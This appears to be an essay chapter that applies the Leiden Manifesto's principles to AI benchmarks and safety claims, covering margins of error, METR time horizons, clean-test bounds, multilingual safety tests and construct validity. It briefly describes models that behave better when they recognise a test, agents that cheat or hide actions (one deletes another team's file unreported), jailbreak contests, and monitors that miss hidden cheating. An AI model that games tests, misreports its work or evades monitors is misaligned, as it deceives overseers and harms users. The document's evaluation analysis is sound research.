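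Adding more voters doesn't remove a preference they share. Prolific found that people slightly favour flattery even after allowing for which model is stronger. Between two otherwise equal answers, a clearly more flattering one would win about 53% of the time. This preference hardly affects the ranking, since a ranking corrected for flattery and similar surface features correlated with the ordinary one at 0.99. It matters more to a developer who trains on the votes, because every model could become more flattering without changing the ranking.

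### Diversity makes rankings less stable

The formula favours tests that differ from one another, but there is a trade-off between this diversity and the stability of the overall ranking. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied 18 suites of tests and measured how much the model rankings differed between tests in each suite, and how far the overall ranking could move after changes that should not matter.

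For suites that average scores, the change was to replace some of the correct answers in a test with random ones. This brings the models' scores closer together without changing their expected order. Take two yes-or-no tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Test 1 with half its answers randomised | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 75 | 80 | 77.5 | 62.5 | 71.25 |

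A is still better on the first test and B on the second, but B now leads overall. No amount of noise could have put B ahead if A had been better on both tests.

In the seven suites that combine scores, together with artificial suites included for comparison, diversity and instability correlated at 0.96 on one measure and 0.77 on another. In the 11 suites that combine models' ranks instead, where instability was tested by adding other models, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. In OpenLLM, a diverse suite of six tests, a model could move about 45 places out of 100 even when at least half of the answers on every test were unchanged.

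Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so these figures show how far a ranking could move, not how far it usually does. They still reveal a problem with the manifesto's advice. The more the tests in a suite differ, the more information they add, but the more the ranking depends on how much each test counts. This instability comes from combining the results into one ranking, so an evaluator can avoid it by publishing the scores separately.

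### Averages, profiles and minimum requirements

A ranking can survive a questionable average, because a buyer who disagrees with the weights can look up the separate scores. A safety claim has less room for this. Suppose an evaluator tests how often three models resist five kinds of dangerous request, and requires at least 85% on each:

| | Scores on the five hazards | Average | Lowest | Meets the requirement? |
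|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99, 99, 99, 99, 60 | 91.2 | 60 | no |
| Model B | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 90 | yes |
| Model C | 97, 96, 84, 95, 98 | 94 | 84 | no |

A has a higher average than B, although it complies with 40% of requests on the fifth hazard. Even a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, separates the two by less than half a point, with A at 89.6.

Whether A's average is misleading depends on how the harm comes about. If all five kinds of failure happen by accident, equally often and with equal consequences, the average is the right measure. In 100 attempts on each hazard, A fails 44 times in total and B fails 50 times. But if a failure on the fifth hazard does ten times as much damage as the others, A's failures count as 404 and B's as 140. Deliberate misuse is worse still, because an attacker who discovers A's weakness will choose it every time, and A's near-perfect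 scores on the other four hazards will offer no protection.

A profile lists the separate scores, so the weakness is visible. It suits a buyer who knows what the model is for. But it doesn't show whether 60 is acceptable, and a developer with 30 scores to publish can draw attention to the best ones.

A minimum requirement for each hazard does settle it, because a good score on one can't make up for a bad score on another. OpenAI's framework works somewhat like this, in that the company doesn't average its ratings for different dangers. If one of the minimums covers harmless requests, a model that refuses everything will fail. Minimums would also prevent a trick that Wang and colleagues found in R-Judge, the benchmark for recognising danger in agents' records. A judge that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 real models, but it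 would fail any requirement to recognise harmless records.

Minimums also have drawbacks. Model C fails by one point on one hazard and is better than B on the other four, so a rigid rule might keep the safer model off the market. Somebody also has to choose the 85, which takes the expert judgement that the first principle calls for. Each extra requirement also makes it more likely that a model fails by bad luck. If a model deserves to pass ten tests, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the model will pass them all only about 60% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by retesting near misses.

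Several tests of the same hazard are still worth having. If they are noisy measurements of the same thing, averaging them makes sense, and the formula shows how much that helps. If they are different methods of attack, the evaluator should look at the most successful one, since an attacker would use that one.

Combining scores cannot correct an error that all the tests share. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could meet every requirement on the list, and adding more tests that it also recognises would only make the result look more convincing. An evaluator who suspects this needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model failing to recognise a test, such as records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

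## How precise can a score or a safety rate be?

Publishing a model's scores separately shows where the model is weak, but not how much each score would have changed with other questions or a second run. The Leiden Manifesto's eighth principle warns against this kind of false precision, and against misplaced concreteness, which means mistaking an indicator for what it is meant to measure.

A benchmark score can lead to both false precision and misplaced concreteness. If a model answers 320 of 400 questions correctly, 80% is an exact record of that test. It becomes an estimate once someone uses it to predict how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. An error bar on that estimate doesn't account for the possibility that such questions are poor evidence of, say, programming skill.

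### The margin of error on a benchmark

If the questions are independent and a random sample of their kind, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. About 95% of tests of this size would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true rate. The margin is 3.9 points either way, so the true rate is plausibly between 76% and 84%.

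Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Developers often report scores to one decimal place. For that decimal to be meaningful, the margin would have to be about 0.05 points, which would take roughly 2.5 million questions at a score of 80%.

Rankings can be more precise than the scores behind them. Suppose a second model gets 83% on the same 400 questions, and only 44 questions separate the two models, with the second alone getting 28 right and the first alone getting 16. The standard error of the 3-point difference is then about 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 if the two scores were unrelated. The smaller error makes the lead less likely to be luck, though still not quite convincing. This extra precision doesn't help a safety claim, which depends on the absolute score.

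### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula understates the margin of error when questions resemble one another. Suppose the 400 questions come in 80 groups of five, each group about one piece of software, and results within a group correlate at 0.5. By the arithmetic used for correlated indicators, each group counts as only about 1.7 independent questions. The benchmark is then as precise as one with 133 independent questions, and the margin of error grows from 3.9 points to 6.8.

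Repeated runs of one task are even more alike. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in METR's current release of results from its software tasks, but those runs cover only 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked how often a model's runs at a task all had the same result. This happened 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length. After the first few attempts at a task, a tenth therefore adds little information about how the model does on that task, and almost none about how it would do on a different one.

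Analysts who work with METR's data allow for this by resampling whole families. They draw 79 families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then recalculate the result. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as their interval. This interval is much wider than one that treats the 24,008 runs as independent, and it reflects the uncertainty much more accurately.

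### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known figure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. To calculate it, METR first times hired professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are usually about four attempts per task. For the 29% of tasks with no valid times, METR used an expert's estimate instead.

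The model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, on which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which is roughly what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the chance reaches 80% only for tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds.

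METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to the others, and it may be right. But a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised also needs to know how long the high-reliability horizon is, not just how it is changing.

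The name "time horizon" can also lead to misplaced concreteness. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of completing each 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again would help.

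### How wide the intervals are

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that a program can check. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

The earlier figures had wide intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In a March research note, METR (2026) describes a factor of two in each direction as common. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, and it has since added harder ones. If the new tasks give similar intervals, an estimate of 27 hours would have a range of about 14 to 54 hours.

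Long tasks are the main difficulty, because few people can be paid to spend days on a test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found that METR's earlier suite had 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and only five of them had measured human times. Even measured times are rough. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too high on average, since some of them are the longest only because of an error. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

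*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human times separately. It includes the people who failed and the uncertainty of an average based on a few attempts, both of which METR's calculation leaves out. The first four rows below come from METR's note and the last two from this check.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way |
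| Another reasonable shape of curve, recent models | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower |
| Correcting for noisy human times, frontier models | perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | a factor of 2.3 either way |

The last row is hypothetical. ErnestScribbler calculated what an error of that size would do, but didn't find one. Ordinary uncertainty in the human times had a smaller effect, widening the intervals by 14%. Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizon, but counting failures raises it, so the table doesn't show that the published figures are consistently too high or too low.

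In one trial, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the record strictly better, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A lower horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less capable.

### A flat stretch in the data

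Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models to test whether METR's curve has the right shape. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated the line from the data instead, it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, which makes the first step much smaller than the second.

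The horizon is unstable when the success rate barely changes with task length. For example, a hypothetical model succeeds at 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is somewhere in between. If its success rate rose by two points on all tasks, the horizon would rise to 30 minutes, and if it fell by two points, the horizon would drop to two minutes. A four-point difference in success rate would look like a fifteenfold difference in ability.

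The new method substantially changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Resampling tasks accounts for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for a curve of the wrong shape. The new method also better predicted results on task families held out of the fitting, on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used, which is a good reason to prefer it. However, the estimates it changes most are for old models. When METR tried other curves, focusing on recent models, the estimates generally stayed within the published intervals.

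The Leiden Manifesto asks for error bars where possible, and METR supplies them. But even an error bar can give false precision if it leaves out some sources of error, so readers also need to know which errors it includes.

### The trend is firmer than the level

In ErnestScribbler's check, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while individual horizons changed far more, as one would expect. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, horizons reported as 1, 2 and 4 hours should have been 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours. Each corrected horizon is still double the one before, so the doubling time stays the same.

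Only errors that affect all tasks alike leave the trend unchanged. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finished faster than a typical professional would have. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, recent models' abilities would be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. A steady trend so far also doesn't establish how it will continue. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the data about equally well, and they give similar results for the past but very different forecasts.

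The importance of uncertainty in a model's horizon depends on how the measurement is used. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which a forecaster can tolerate. But suppose a developer's policy required stronger safeguards once a model's horizon reached 40 hours. A model measured at 27 hours might really be at 12, below the limit, or at 62, above it. The people applying the policy would be wise to set the limit low enough to allow for that uncertainty.

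### Right on average and right every time

A single percentage also doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

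A score of 97% on 544 questions has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the order of the top five on a single try is uncertain. But the drop to 86% is far too large to be sampling error.

Two models can score 97% for different reasons. One answers 97% of the questions correctly every time and always misses the rest, so it would still score 97% if it had to be right five times in a row. Another has an independent 97% chance of being right on each try at any question, so it would get all five tries right on only 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the questions. The drop in the real models' scores shows that at least some of their errors are random, or depend on small changes in wording or pictures.

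Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. They made their own questions hard for models by building them from questions that some model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The gap between best and worst performance might therefore be smaller on ordinary easy questions, or on text alone. Still, a user who relies on a model hundreds of times a day cares more about consistency than about the result of a single try.

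Unpredictable errors are a nuisance to a user who can't tell which answer is wrong, but running the model several times and comparing the answers may catch them. Repeated runs won't catch an error the model makes every time, and an attacker who finds such an error can share it with others.

### What a clean test can show

The standard-error formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, which is the result safety testers hope for. When *p* is 0, the formula gives an error of 0, which would wrongly imply that ten trials without a failure prove a model never fails.

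A better method starts with the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the model fails in a share *p* of cases. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For small *p*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

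After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses, or 1,000 in a million. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million uses, a tester would need three million clean trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1,580 failures in a million.

GPT-6 Astra scored 0% when OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their permitted target. Under the bound, that score would allow a true rate of up to 3% if it came from 100 independent runs, or up to 0.3% if it came from 1,000. Either result would show a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%, but wouldn't support a claim that the model almost never goes beyond its target.

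The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a tester gets to 3,000 by running 30 prompts 100 times each, and the model nearly always treats a prompt the same way, the bound for new prompts is closer to one in 10 than to one in 1,000. Suppose instead that 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails at half of those. It would then fail 5,000 times in a million uses, five times the supposed maximum, even though it never failed in the test.

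Attackers make the resemblance even harder to achieve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the results of a public contest Gray Swan ran in November 2026, in which people tried to break models' safeguards. Participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. With so many attempts, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about a hundredth of a percentage point. But the attempts came from 4,508 people, and only 1,179 of them ever succeeded, averaging 133 successes each. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who took part and how long they kept trying, and a different group might have produced quite a different one.

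An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. Attacks on the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, so a clumsy attacker might never succeed and a skilled one might need far fewer than 1,000. The 0.3% rate is useful for comparing Terra with the least resistant model, at 11.4%, but a safety claim about determined attackers needs a different measure.

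### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's tracker also ranks 20 models by how often they cheat when working as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Each model's rate is an average over the scenarios.

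GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, followed by three more OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Sol had 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen had 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates are more precise if the cheating is spread evenly across scenarios. Fable's 4.1% could mean that it cheats about once in 25 runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one scenario and almost never in the others. In the first case, each run is a separate piece of evidence, but in the second, the rate depends on whether Gray Swan happened to include that scenario. The table gives the standard error of the difference between pairs of models in both cases, assuming 125 runs per model (five in each scenario) and independent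 results for the two models. A difference should be at least about twice its standard error before anyone takes it seriously.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error, cheating spread evenly | Standard error, cheating concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 10.6 | 4.2 | 9.5 |
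| Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Grok 4.7 | 32.3 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 6.2 | 14.0 |

The design easily supports the claim that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more than the models near the top. It can't settle which of those two cheats more, whether Fable cheats less than Neon, or which of Neon and Hydrogen cheats more. More variants per scenario would shrink the errors in the "evenly" column but barely change those in the last column, and METR's mostly unanimous runs suggest that the last column may be more accurate. Even its errors may be too small, because scenarios in the same environment may resemble one another, and there are only 11 environments. But every model faced the same scenarios, so comparing two models scenario by scenario could separate some pairs that the averages can't.

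The order at the top is the least certain. A model would get Astra's 0.8% if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. It would get Sol's 1.1% if it cheated slightly more often in that one scenario. If Gray Swan added a 26th scenario in which Astra always cheated, Astra's average would rise to 4.6%, above Fable's present rate. Even a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could cheat in up to about 11% of similar ones, by the exact version of the 3/*n* rule.

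Sampling is only one source of error, because cheating also has to be detected before it can be counted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly describes its counts as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. If a monitor misses the same share of every model's cheating, the rates are all too low but the ranking of models is still correct. The ranking becomes less reliable too if better models are also better at hiding their cheating.

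A customer choosing an agent can reasonably use the tracker to avoid the models at the bottom. But a company can't reliably estimate how many incidents to expect by multiplying Astra's 0.8% by the number of jobs it gives Astra. Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios to study cheating, and a company's own work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat, or ones where cheating does far more damage.

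## Should scores depend on purpose, place and field?

The mismatch between Gray Swan's scenarios and a company's own work resembles one in research evaluation, where a panel judged historians by their journal articles. The Leiden Manifesto addresses such mismatches by asking evaluators to measure research against its mission (principle 2), protect excellence in locally relevant research (principle 3) and account for differences between fields (principle 6). Its concern is that people do different kinds of work and a single measure suits only some of them. A frontier model is a single product, but people use it for different purposes, in different languages and on different subjects.

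### A mission, a use and a route to harm

The second principle assumes that whoever is being evaluated has a goal. If a crop research institute's goal is to help farmers, an evaluator can look at what farmers planted instead of counting citations. A general-purpose model has no such goal. People may use the same model to translate a contract, repair a database and write a phishing email.

For ranking models, the nearest equivalent to a mission is the buyer's stated use. For a safety claim, it is a stated route to harm that specifies who does what, with what help from the model, and who gets hurt. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is organised this way, with separate threat models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, for loss of control over the model, and for AI that automates AI research.

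The equivalence is weak because a research programme can reasonably set its own goals, but a developer that sets its own list of harms could leave out the ones its model makes easier. Attackers also have purposes, and they won't declare them in advance. Outsiders therefore need a say in the list, a requirement the manifesto did not need to include.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

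A test with a stated use must also measure how well the model does in that use, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task it sets and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

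A task can fail to measure the intended phenomenon in ways that are easy to overlook. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle large, awkward ones.

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model reduced those to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. These are some of the main counts:

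| What the benchmark papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions counted in the first row (47.8%) were of things whose meaning people dispute, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people would accept. Benchmarks of alignment often had this problem, since they measure qualities such as "harmlessness". A safety claim can avoid some of this dispute by naming the harm. Experts who disagree about whether a model is harmless can probably still agree on whether it gave someone working instructions for a nerve agent.

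A test of whether a model can follow directions on a map may be valid without being anyone's real job, so the table is not a count of bad benchmarks. The reviewers' classifications were also rough. When 46 of the papers got a second review, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The count of human baselines is probably among the more reliable figures, because a reader can usually see whether a paper has one. The review stops in 2024, so it offers little evidence about the newer commercial benchmarks in today's indexes.

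### Test tasks and office work

Two companies have recently published data from their own offices, which makes it possible to see how closely a good public test, METR's time horizon, agrees with real use. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours by November 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how coding agents performed on work given to them by the company's researchers. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and labeled whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks with an unclear outcome. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successes on tasks estimated at four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

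OpenAI revised its method for a November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the new figures, which count only tasks that agents finished without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the middle of the two October bands, reaches 50% at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

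The writer Ramez Naam thinks this discredits the public charts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds METR-style estimates 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But he extrapolated the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on Epoch's index; they are not measurements. If the curve behind METR's 27-hour result has the same shape as Claude Opus 4.6's curve in March, the 80% horizon is about 2 hours 40 minutes. Extending the curve through OpenAI's October figures to shorter tasks gives an internal 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The gap is then a factor of ten, still very large but less than a third of Naam's 33-fold gap for OpenAI.

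Several differences between the two measurements could explain the gap. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and a program can check most of them, whereas a colleague's request may be vague or impossible. If a researcher steps in halfway because they have changed their mind, the task no longer counts as finished without help, even if the agent could have finished it alone. METR mostly measures how long people take, whereas OpenAI uses a classifier to estimate this. OpenAI's figures also cover whichever models its researchers used, while the 27-hour figure is for the best public model. Some of the gap is surely real, because METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

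OpenAI added that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers now assign harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Naam is right that nobody should read 27 hours as a forecast of office work, but "wrong" is too strong. METR's figure is better for comparing two companies' models, because both attempt the same tasks. OpenAI's is better for deciding how much work OpenAI can hand over, although its average combines very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) wrongly gives the second result as a 75% failure rate in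 its summary, because that 75% includes tasks the agents completed with some help.

Whether a benchmark or real office work is the more relevant evidence depends on the safety claim. Someone who uses a model to break into a network can see at once whether an attempt worked, discard the failures and try again. That is closer to METR's checkable tasks than to a day's work at OpenAI, so a low success rate in the office would be falsely reassuring. Office work is better evidence than a benchmark for the claim that AI is not yet speeding up AI research dangerously, because that harm would begin in the office. In its safety report, Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

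### The same model in ten languages

The third principle comes from the experience of Spanish sociologists, whose work on local questions hardly shows up in a mostly English database. A safety test in English can similarly miss unsafe behavior in other languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced XSafety, which it calls the first multilingual safety benchmark, and found that widely used models were significantly less safe in other languages than in English. A simple change to the prompt could close part of this gap, cutting ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42%. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) also found significant differences between languages, but it used an AI judge that may itself have been worse at scoring answers in some languages.

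National AI institutes checked this with human annotators in a joint exercise led by Singapore. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and annotators who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

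On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Readers can't tell from the results which model was which. Other languages tended to score slightly below English, and all came within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, the two models did about 8% and 14% worse in English than in their best language. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

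The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful information anyway, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. These errors are about as large as the gap between languages that the test was meant to detect, and they can hide it. Suppose 90% of a model's English answers and 78% of its Japanese answers are acceptable. If the judge grades the English answers correctly but passes half of the bad Japanese ones, the Japanese score rises to 89% and the measured gap shrinks from 12 points to 1.

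The exercise is better evidence about testing than about models. Its results don't show how safe current frontier models are in Kiswahili, because the two models tested date from 2024, most results come from a single run, and most languages had few annotators.

### Translated tests and local ones

Translation caused several problems that more prompts would not have solved. One question was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which speakers would find impolite. A scoring program that looks for "I can't help with that" might miss a polite refusal. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, one model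 produced nonsense about a village in the United States and the film industry. An answer like that harms nobody, but counting it as safe would raise a model's safety score because its Telugu was poor.

The question about Yokohama probably came from a dataset that Japan's National Institute of Informatics built, and it would have been natural in Japanese. A test written for one place loses its local relevance when it is translated for use elsewhere. For Spanish sociology, the manifesto recommended metrics based on good literature in Spanish. The equivalent for AI is a test of local dangers written by local speakers. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), for instance, covers the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia.

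Local tests are hard to compare with one another. If a model scores 85% on a Malay test and 75% on a French one with different questions, the French questions may just be harder. Translated prompts are therefore more useful for comparing languages, while local tests are more useful for assessing a claim that a model is safe in a particular country.

It also matters who designs a local test. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that the institute did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation, and found no record that it had a right to do so. The paper classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Japan and Australia, by contrast, also ran their own tests. The label is harsh for an exercise meant to develop a common method, but a Kenyan team that chose the questions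 might have asked about dangers that nobody in Singapore had thought of.

### From scholars to users

The manifesto's third principle guards against treating the results of a mainly English-language tool as universal, and people make the same mistake in AI. The manifesto protects scholars, because an English-language database makes a Spanish sociologist's work look worse than it is. In AI, it is users who need protection, since an English-language safety test can make a model look safer than it is for someone in Nairobi.

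Misuse also makes poor safeguards in Kiswahili a danger to people who don't speak it. A criminal in London can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards and translate the answer back. Research evaluation has no equivalent, since undervaluing Spanish sociology doesn't make English sociology worse. The third principle is therefore stronger for safety claims than for research evaluation, although the reason for it is different.

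The argument is more modest when scores are used to rank models. A hospital in Hyderabad needs to know which model is best in Telugu, which a global average may not show. A buyer who works only in English can ignore the Telugu results.

### Percentiles and human baselines

The sixth principle addresses the fact that papers are cited more in some fields than in others. The Leiden Manifesto calls percentiles the most robust correction. An evaluator ranks the papers in a field by citations and records where each one falls, for example in the top 1%, 10% or 20%. Twelve citations might put a mathematics paper in the top 10% of its field but leave a cell biology paper in the bottom half.

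Percentiles also limit the influence of a single extreme paper. A university might have 100 papers that average 8 citations each, with ten in the top 10% of their fields. If one of the other papers had received 2,000 citations instead of 8, the average would be about 28, but the share in the top 10% would only go from 10% to 11%, because each paper counts once however often it is cited.

An AI evaluator could rank a model against other models in the same way, but a percentile among 20 models moves in steps of five points, and adding a few weak old models to the list raises the other models' percentiles. Comparison with people is often more informative. A model that scores 60% on a test is slightly worse than experts if they score 65%, but far ahead of them if they score 20%.

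Dividing by the experts' score doesn't change the order of models on any one test. It matters when someone combines tests, as in this invented example:

| | Test 1 (experts 65%) | Test 2 (experts 20%) | Average score | Average score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Model B | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 1.83 |

B has the higher average, but A is further ahead of the experts. Which ranking is fairer depends on why the experts did badly on the second test. Each point on that test now counts more than three times as much as a point on the first, which makes sense if the questions are very hard but not if the answer key is full of mistakes. An evaluator could instead report the share of experts that each model beats. This avoids the problem, but once the models beat all the experts, they all get 100% and the measure no longer separates them.

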